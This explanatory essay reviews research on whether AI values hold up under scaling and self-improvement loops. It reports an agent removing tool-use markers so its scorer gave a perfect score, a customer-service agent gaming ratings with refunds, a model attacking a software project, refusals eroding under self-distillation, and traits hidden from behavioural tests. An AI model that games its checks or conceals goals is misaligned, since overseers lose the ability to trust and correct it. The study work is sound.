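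Averaging several independent answers reduces their variance but doesn't change their bias. With 32 answers, about 3 percent of the variance remains. This works well for advice, since a hospital can ask for 32 recommendations, but badly for actions such as surgery, since the same operation can't be performed 32 times on one patient.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may often resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will be better at achieving it, and the consistent part of the error could become the larger part.

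### What the incoherence ratio says about goals

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) summarized their study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, writing that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. Critics have disputed both the measurements and what they imply.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle what longer reasoning does. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers. The hot mess paper partly addresses this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were clearly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So long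 reasoning may often indicate that a model is struggling with a question, rather than cause the incoherence.

The finding about size has a more serious problem. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the original study's code on invented sets of nine answers to a multiple-choice question.

| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
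| Four right, the rest split three and two between two wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three for each of the three options, as if at random | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine counts as completely incoherent, more so than one that answers at random. This is because the calculation in effect treats a model's most common answer as its average answer. When that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and every mistake counts as variance.

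For a set of questions, the ratio is roughly how often a model departs from its usual answer divided by how often it is wrong. Suppose a small model answers one question correctly 7 times out of 10 and gives the same wrong answer to another all 10 times. It departs from its usual answers 3 times and is wrong 13 times, so its ratio is 0.23. A larger model that gets each question right 9 times out of 10 departs twice and is wrong twice, so its ratio is 1, even though its answers vary less.

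Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's data on three model families with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. This greatly weakens the claim that size can make models less coherent, at least on multiple-choice tests. It doesn't explain away the result for longer reasoning, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the ratio.

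Even if the ratio worked perfectly, it would still be unclear how much scattered answers reveal about goals. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence is close to 1, but the critic sees no reason to think it won't coherently pursue a goal that people oppose. A rock is extremely coherent by the same measure. The critic also complains that the study basically assumes away models that deceive their developers.

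Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-authored the study and proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023, replied that this hypothetical model would put people in a much better position. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

His reply is convincing about mistakes on the task that researchers measure, but it doesn't establish that a model's goal varies whenever its answers do. An AI that cares only about the hospital's quality score could misread a different kind of scan each day and still care about nothing else. If it hid this goal by answering test questions correctly, its answers would show neither bias nor variance. Erratic mistakes limit how well an agent can carry out a plan with many steps, so the study is better evidence about how reliably models complete long tasks than about what they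 are trying to do.

According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. A developer who sees the ratio rise would not know which kind to fix.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues asked models simple questions with one-letter answers, and their utility model treats variation in the answers as noise around a fixed value. Hägele and colleagues measured the variation itself, mostly on tasks that models often fail. On easy tasks, they too found that larger models were more coherent.

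A model can become steadier in each choice and still fail erratically on more of its tasks, if the tasks grow faster than its reliability. Suppose a small model makes a random slip in 5 percent of its steps, and people give it tasks of ten steps. It completes about 60 percent of them without a slip. A larger model slips in only 1 percent of its steps, so people give it tasks of a hundred steps, and it completes about 37 percent of them without a slip.

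Simple questions can also fail to show how a model behaves during a long task. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project even though it often gave the right answer when asked about the attack separately, so a test made up of such questions would have found its answers fairly consistent. Graham and colleagues ran a similar test, asking 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 short, clear questions 20 times each. The models took an average of about 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 means that a model never contradicted itself. The researchers stress that a good score does not prove that a model is coherent.

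### Springing back towards pretraining

A model can also be steady in a way its developers don't want, by holding on to what it learned before alignment training. Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University called this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), and claimed that it grows with model size. An elastic model resists alignment training at first, and further training makes it spring back towards its pretrained behaviour.

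Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. In their theory, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, new training should damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The proof relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which they say needs more study.

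To test the theory, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on a smaller number of negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models trained on more positive or safe examples started out better but declined faster, and then levelled off. When they repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

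Three fairly small models are weak evidence for a trend, and Ji and colleagues left it to future work to measure whether elasticity increases with size. A simpler explanation for the faster decline may be that larger models often learn more from each example, so they picked up the bad behaviour sooner. Because the new training taught the opposite of the old, the experiment can't easily separate learning the new data from reverting to earlier behaviour.

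Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided this difficulty by using harmless data. They started with 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and calculated each one's gradient, which measures how strongly it would push the model's weights to change. They then trained copies of a model, each on 3,000 of these examples chosen for their large gradients, for their moderate gradients, or at random.

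Before this training, harmful requests succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 2.1 percent of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 18.4 percent of the time when the model had been trained on the large-gradient examples, 12.7 percent on the random ones and 5.8 percent on the moderate ones. The large-gradient examples also moved the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned one, as elasticity predicts. These examples tended to call for very short answers, whereas the aligned model usually gave long ones.

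These results support the idea that models are pulled back towards pretraining, but show that the pull depends heavily on which examples a model sees. Developers can reduce it by leaving some examples out, at least in models of this size. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the damage, because the direction of the changes matched a return to pretraining only modestly and only in some parts of the network. The study also didn't test whether the pull is stronger in larger models, so that part of the 2024 claim is unsettled. If the same damage occurs in larger systems, a laboratory that keeps training one model for new skills could weaken the model's values in every improvement cycle without using any harmful data.

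### Different models and one changing system

Most of the evidence about capability compares different models. None of the studies made a small model rapidly more capable and tracked its values as it changed. Comparisons between model sizes are also hard to interpret because, as Ajayi and colleagues point out, developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so a small model's coherence may partly come from a large one.

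Coherence within each version also doesn't guarantee stability between versions. Suppose a system goes through three versions. The first ranks comfort first, independence second and long life third. The second ranks independence first, long life second and comfort third. The third ranks long life first, comfort second and independence third. Each ranking is free of cycles, so all three versions would get a perfect score on a test for cycles. Yet each upgrade reverses the system's preference on two of the three pairs. To detect the change, researchers would have to compare each version's ranking with those of earlier versions.

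Two findings offer indirect evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely than those of smaller models do, which suggests that capable successors might tend to share values. They suspect the cause is overlapping training data, mostly human writing. A seed AI that learned increasingly from its own output might lose that common source. But Wang and colleagues found that, on work assignments, models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. Some preferences may therefore change as capability grows, even while each model's choices become more consistent.

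Graham and colleagues came closer to following a single system by comparing GPT-4.1 with versions of it that had received extra training on narrow topics. A version trained to write insecure code took about 2.4 incompatible positions per question. When asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, it sometimes said that it wanted power and sometimes that it wanted to make the world a better place. The two least coherent versions had also become worse at school mathematics. Other versions had not, but still contradicted themselves more than leading models usually do. For versions trained on politically slanted economics, mixing an equal amount of ordinary data into the training restored coherence.

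A little extra training can therefore make a model much less consistent, sometimes without any measurable loss of ability. But none of this training was meant to make GPT-4.1 more capable, so it doesn't show how a rapid gain in capability would have affected the model's values.

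## What happens to values in working self-improvement loops

Researchers have built small systems that change themselves over many rounds or train their own successors, and have tested how the systems' behaviour changes. Some systems came to comply with most harmful requests, while in other experiments an implanted trait barely changed over twenty cycles. The results depend largely on which part of the system changes and on whether each cycle builds on the previous version's weights or starts again from the original model.

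### Four things an agent can change about itself

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They called self-improvement with unintended harmful results "misevolution" and looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, the memory of past tasks, the tools, and the workflow, which is the program that calls the model and combines its answers.

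To study self-improvement that changes a model's weights, researchers tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but every model gave fewer safe answers afterwards. The researchers followed two models through 200 steps of this training and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that had taught itself to use a computer changed more visibly, losing its habits of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites. Extra safety training helped only a little, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

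An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. In one test, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems, wrote down strategies from its attempts, and kept these notes in its prompt. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's workflow to raise its score on programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write malicious code.

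| What changed | Stage | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory | After 3 rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Memory | With a partial fix | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | After 20 rounds | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Workflow | With a partial fix | 13.1% | 77.5% |

Both fixes were short instructions. One told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, and the other told it to consider safety when combining answers.

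The new workflow looked harmless. It asked the model for three separate solutions and then chose among them, but the choosing step could favour a more detailed solution even when it was more harmful. This could remove most refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 percent of the time, so a step that preferred any solution to a refusal would almost always have a solution to choose. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows that an agent can behave much worse even when the model inside it has exactly the same dispositions as before.

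Memory can also teach an agent a bad shortcut. The researchers gave agents records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the feedback each action received. One medical agent, whose records favoured reassurance, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models followed such shortcuts in more than 60 percent of the test cases, and never did so without the records. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the figure doesn't indicate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

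In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, however, an agent learned a shortcut from its own experience. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A reviewer who tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and would have had no reason to expect such a sudden change from the gradual decline that the researchers saw in self-trained models.

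The findings about tools are weaker evidence about values. On average, agents created and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of tests. When they considered adopting public software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.28 percent of the time. An agent that overlooks a security hole may just be bad at security, and these tests had no earlier, safer version of the agent for comparison. Asking the agents to check for danger raised the refusal rate to about 69 percent in two models, so the agents had failed partly because they hadn't checked.

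Refusals are also only a narrow sign of a system's values. The agents with new memories or workflows still had their original weights, so deleting the notes or restoring the old workflow should bring their refusals back. Self-training changes the weights, and Shao and colleagues could not fully repair the damage with more training.

### An agent that disabled its own test

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code while the language model underneath stays fixed. It tests each change on programming tasks instead of having to prove that the change is worthwhile, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, and it keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent.

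In a separate experiment, the team asked the system to fix a fault in the agent, which sometimes reported using a tool, for example to run tests, when it had not. A scoring program detected these false reports using markers that recorded genuine tool use. One version of the agent removed the markers, so the program found no false reports and gave it a perfect score, although the fault was still there.

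This could happen without the underlying model acquiring a new goal. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will keep a version that disables the test, whether the model was trying to cheat or only removed output that looked unnecessary. Wu and colleagues' statistical guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that no candidate can alter the evaluator. In this experiment, the agent could alter the markers, and people found the problem by inspecting its changes.

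### A drift index that does not measure goals

Sahoo and colleagues report the most reassuring figures. They tested an 8-billion-parameter language model on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering, prompting it to improve its work in each of up to 20 cycles. Quality rose by 18.3 percent on code, 16.8 percent on mathematics and 3.8 percent on truthfulness. The model's average score on a "Goal Drift Index" was between 0.32 and 0.35 for each kind of task, below a danger threshold of 0.44.

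Despite its name, the index measures how far the model's outputs have moved from its earlier outputs. It combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). These weights come from a fit to human judgements of drift, so the index has some connection to what people care about. But a model's output changes a great deal when it replaces a wrong proof with a right one, even though its goal stays the same, and may change very little when it starts to subtly distort the truth in its usual style.

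The averages are also low partly because the procedure stops work on a task as soon as the index passes its threshold, which limits how much high drift it can record. Stopping there may be a sensible safeguard, but the low averages do not show that an unsupervised loop would stay within the same limits.

The results are also inconsistent about how many tasks converged, meaning that their quality stabilized. One passage gives the rate as 27.5 percent but the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5 percent. Elsewhere the rate is 91.5 or 91.0 percent, and in a caption 72.5 percent of tasks did not converge. The paper counts 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, although its rules stop a task at convergence, typically at the eighth or ninth cycle. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the figures support only the modest claim that a model repeatedly revising its answers did not keep moving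 further from where it began.

The difference between kinds of task may be the more useful finding. The model broke none of the researchers' rules on code or mathematics but broke them 170 times on truthfulness, mostly by making things up or sounding too confident. It also improved least on truthfulness. A program can check code and arithmetic much more easily than the honesty of an answer, so a self-improving system may improve most reliably in areas that reveal little about its values.

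### Training on one's own answers

Pope worries more about AIs that refine their own training data than about AIs that improve algorithms. Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler wrote a research agenda on the subject, "Supervising AIs improving AIs". They point out that models are already good at simple work such as selecting and rewriting texts.

In one of the agenda's examples, a model improves its training data by removing texts it considers implausible. If it is slightly biased against some group of people, it will tend to discard favourable texts about them, and its successor will learn a stronger bias from what remains. Suppose, for illustration, that half the texts about a group are favourable and that each version wrongly discards 5 percent of the favourable ones it receives. After twenty cycles, only about 26 percent of the remaining texts are favourable, even if the discard rate never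 rises.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found no similar compounding of misalignment in most of the loops it tested, although Anthropic has warned of it. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave a language model one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism. They then had the model write texts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those texts, and repeated the process with the new model. A second AI rated how strongly each version expressed the trait, on a scale up to 100.

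The traits mostly faded or stayed level, in some runs for 20 cycles. When the texts were free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs. When the models learned from example conversations, growth was fragile. In one case, adding two examples to the 24 that had implanted the trait made it fade instead of grow. When the researchers repeated some of the successful runs with different random numbers, growth returned in five of ten attempts for flattery and in none of ten for superstitious optimism. A trait that did grow usually damaged the model's writing, and one superstitious model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

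Preference optimisation gave a different result. Roe and colleagues marked the latest version's answers as better than the original model's, and kept training the same model from one cycle to the next. Traits grew reliably under a wide range of settings, and the models often remained fairly coherent. The growth almost disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. Continued preference training pushes the model further from its starting point each time, whereas imitation makes a slightly imperfect copy of a fixed target. Something similar could happen if a company kept updating a chatbot on the ratings of users who like flattery.

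*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes another kind of loop, based on self-distillation, in which safe behaviour eroded even though the model started from its own safe answers.

1. The model receives a request together with some extra text, such as a harmless remark or feedback.
2. Training adjusts the model so that it responds to the request alone as it would have responded with the extra text.
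3. The adjusted model takes the place of the original, and the process repeats.

The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. Certain harmless remarks gradually led the models to comply, and the change spread to requests not in the training set. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe questions, one 14-billion-parameter model went from complying with 31 percent to 97 percent, and another from 26 to 94 percent. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also raised compliance, from 31 percent to as much as 64. A remark containing an instruction not to help did not raise compliance in this way.

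The researchers suspect that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. This training copies the probabilities of all the words the model might have chosen, not only the one it chose, so a shift can pass to the next round while every visible answer is still a refusal. In an invented example, if the odds of a compliant opening start at 1 to 1,000 and double each round, the model opens this way 3 percent of the time after five rounds, about half the time after ten, and 97 percent of the time after fifteen. Someone who read only a few answers in the early rounds would probably not notice the change.

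These figures are close to the worst case because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report each model at its most harmful stage, excluding stages at which more than 5 percent of its output was nonsense. Further training eventually produced mostly nonsense. Randomly chosen ordinary, harmless requests did not cause the problem. The models kept their skill at mathematics and following instructions, but the training wasn't meant to improve it, so the experiment doesn't show that a gain in ability causes the loss of safety. The effect did grow with model size across six models, perhaps because larger models respond more to extra text in a prompt.

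The two sets of experiments are fairly consistent with each other. A trait tended to grow when each cycle continued from the last version's weights and pushed in the same direction, and tended to fade when a fresh copy of the original model had to learn it again. Restarting therefore looks like a useful precaution, but a seed AI that returns to its original weights also loses any skill it doesn't relearn from its training data.

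### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Restarting from the original model and filtering the data is a limited precaution, because a filter can't always remove every trace of an unwanted trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025. They had a model that liked owls write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A second model trained on them came to like owls too. Models trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned model likewise became misaligned. Cloud and his colleagues called this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

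A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, but this generally requires both to start from the same model or from models that behave alike. The training that gave the teacher its trait moved its weights in some direction, which also slightly affected the numbers it wrote. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by moving in a similar direction, and so picks up some of the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved that, from a shared starting point, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot make the student less like the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher. A laboratory that restarts each cycle from one original model meets this condition.

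A teacher model can pass its misalignment to a student model even if the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training a student on harmless prompts. The student either imitated the teacher's texts, matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those texts, or wrote its own answers while the teacher scored the words it chose. Misalignment passed to the student in all three cases, and more strongly through scoring than through imitation.

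Askin and colleagues also separated the effects of the teacher and the data by keeping the teacher fixed and changing the data. The data determined how much misalignment a student inherited, while the teacher determined which kinds of task it appeared on. A student was most likely to misbehave on the kind of task on which its teacher was misaligned, such as giving advice, even when the subject changed from medicine to finance. If a hospital's AI trained its successor by scoring the successor's answers, the hospital would need to know whether the older system was sound, in addition to inspecting the answers for harmful content.

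In the same study, training on aligned examples restored good behaviour broadly, even when the examples came from a different task and subject. An aligned teacher had the same effect. The experiments covered only single steps from one teacher to one student, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show what would happen to a trait, or to a repair, over many generations.

### Whether a trait fades or only becomes silent

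In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended the owl experiment to chains of ten generations. They taught three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and had each one write 30,000 answers to requests for number sequences. They kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy wrote the numbers for the next generation, and so on.

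When researchers asked the models to choose an animal, the three trained on text about owls mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation trained on numbers and to 21.1 percent by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The researchers also measured changes in the models' internal activity. For each chain, they used the other two owl-loving teachers to find the direction in which the training had shifted this activity, then measured how far each generation had shifted in that direction. By the tenth generation, the shift was still about 57 percent as large as the teacher's, so it faded considerably more slowly than the behaviour did.

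The trait had faded, and in some conditions it was also present without showing in the model's answers. Each training conversation had begun with the model's standard opening instruction, known as a system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal shift still appeared on all 20 test questions. They also calculated how a tenth-generation model's internal activity differed from the original's and added this difference to an untouched copy of the original. At the highest strength tested, that copy mentioned owls in about 19 percent of its answers without the system prompt, averaged over the three chains.

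A clean result on a behavioural test may therefore depend on the test conditions. Looking inside the model helps, but the method used here required the teacher models, and the researchers already knew which trait to look for. An engineer checking a new system for a flaw nobody had thought of would have neither advantage. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on.

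It is also unclear how long the trait would last. If the internal shift kept shrinking as it did over the first ten generations, each doubling of the chain's length would remove about 7 percent of what remained, and the hundredth generation would still have 45 percent of the teacher's shift. But ten generations are too few to tell whether the shift would fall very slowly to zero or level off. The researchers also chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the results may not be typical. Vo and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model, and other researchers have found that subliminal learning disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights instead. If that holds in general, the effect may matter less for the main training of large models.

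### Models that edit their own principles

In all of these loops, values changed as a side effect. Ramez Naam instead let AI models change their values deliberately, by editing the documents that set out their guiding principles (*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, 2026). Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. Each also gave the wellbeing of users and society more weight than that of the company that made it. Naam calls the experiment "surprisingly positive", but also warns about Anthropic and about loss of control.

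The result does not fit well with the simplest version of Omohundro's argument, which predicts that an agent will leave its goals alone. The models may have already valued honesty and stated their aims more clearly, or they may have written what people usually write when asked to improve a code of ethics. Either way, placing users above the company is a real change of priorities. Many people would welcome it, but it means that a system rewriting its principles might not keep the ones its developers chose.

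Models also do not always act on the principles they state. Claude Mythos 5 often stated correctly that an attack would harm a real person and then carried it out, so a model that adds a rule about honesty has not necessarily become more honest. It would be more informative to train a successor on the edited document, measure its behaviour, and let it edit the document in turn.

### What a test of speed would require

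None of these studies varied the speed of improvement. Roe and colleagues came closest by changing the amount of data and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. More data per cycle helped traits last but did not make them grow more often. These settings affect how much a model changes in a cycle, which is different from how much more capable it becomes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared models of different fixed sizes. In the chains of owl-loving models, no generation was supposed to be more capable than the one before.

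A proper comparison would bring identical copies of one model to the same higher level of ability by different routes, measure each gain on tests not used in training, and then compare the copies' values. The groups might look like this.

| Group | Cycles | Gain per cycle | Time for review and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 | 6% | 48 hours after every cycle |
| Fast, one review | 12 | 6% | 48 hours after the last cycle |
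| Fast, short reviews | 12 | 6% | 4 hours after every cycle |
| One large step | 1 | 100% | 48 hours after the only cycle |

All four groups roughly double their ability. The slow group represents a laboratory that runs one cycle a month and reviews each version properly. The two fast groups represent a laboratory that runs all twelve cycles in one month with the same number of reviewers. If the slow group's values hold up better, it is probably because people had more time to correct errors. Comparing the fast group that has one review with the group that takes one large step would show whether step size matters when the amount of review is the same. That comparison is the hardest to make fair, because a method that doubles a model's ability at once may differ from the gradual method in other ways.

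The researchers would have to compare every version with the original, because small changes between neighbouring versions are easy to miss. They should test behaviour under several system prompts and also examine internal activity. They would also need to find changes that nobody had predicted, for which Pope and his colleagues propose collecting conversations from an old and a new version, sorting them by topic, and looking for topics that come mostly from one of the two. If 90 percent of the praise for geese came from the new version, its training had probably made it more favourable towards geese.

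One run per group would prove very little, because repeated runs often came out differently in Roe's experiments. If values went badly wrong in 10 percent of slow runs and 30 percent of fast ones, researchers would need about 60 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That many runs would be affordable only with fairly small models, but the erosion that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found was worse in larger ones.

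The system should choose its own changes in half of the runs, and a fixed program should choose them in the other half. The argument for goal preservation applies only to a system that influences what it becomes. If the motive to preserve goals has any practical effect, the values of systems that choose their own changes should drift less, and the difference should grow as the systems become more capable.
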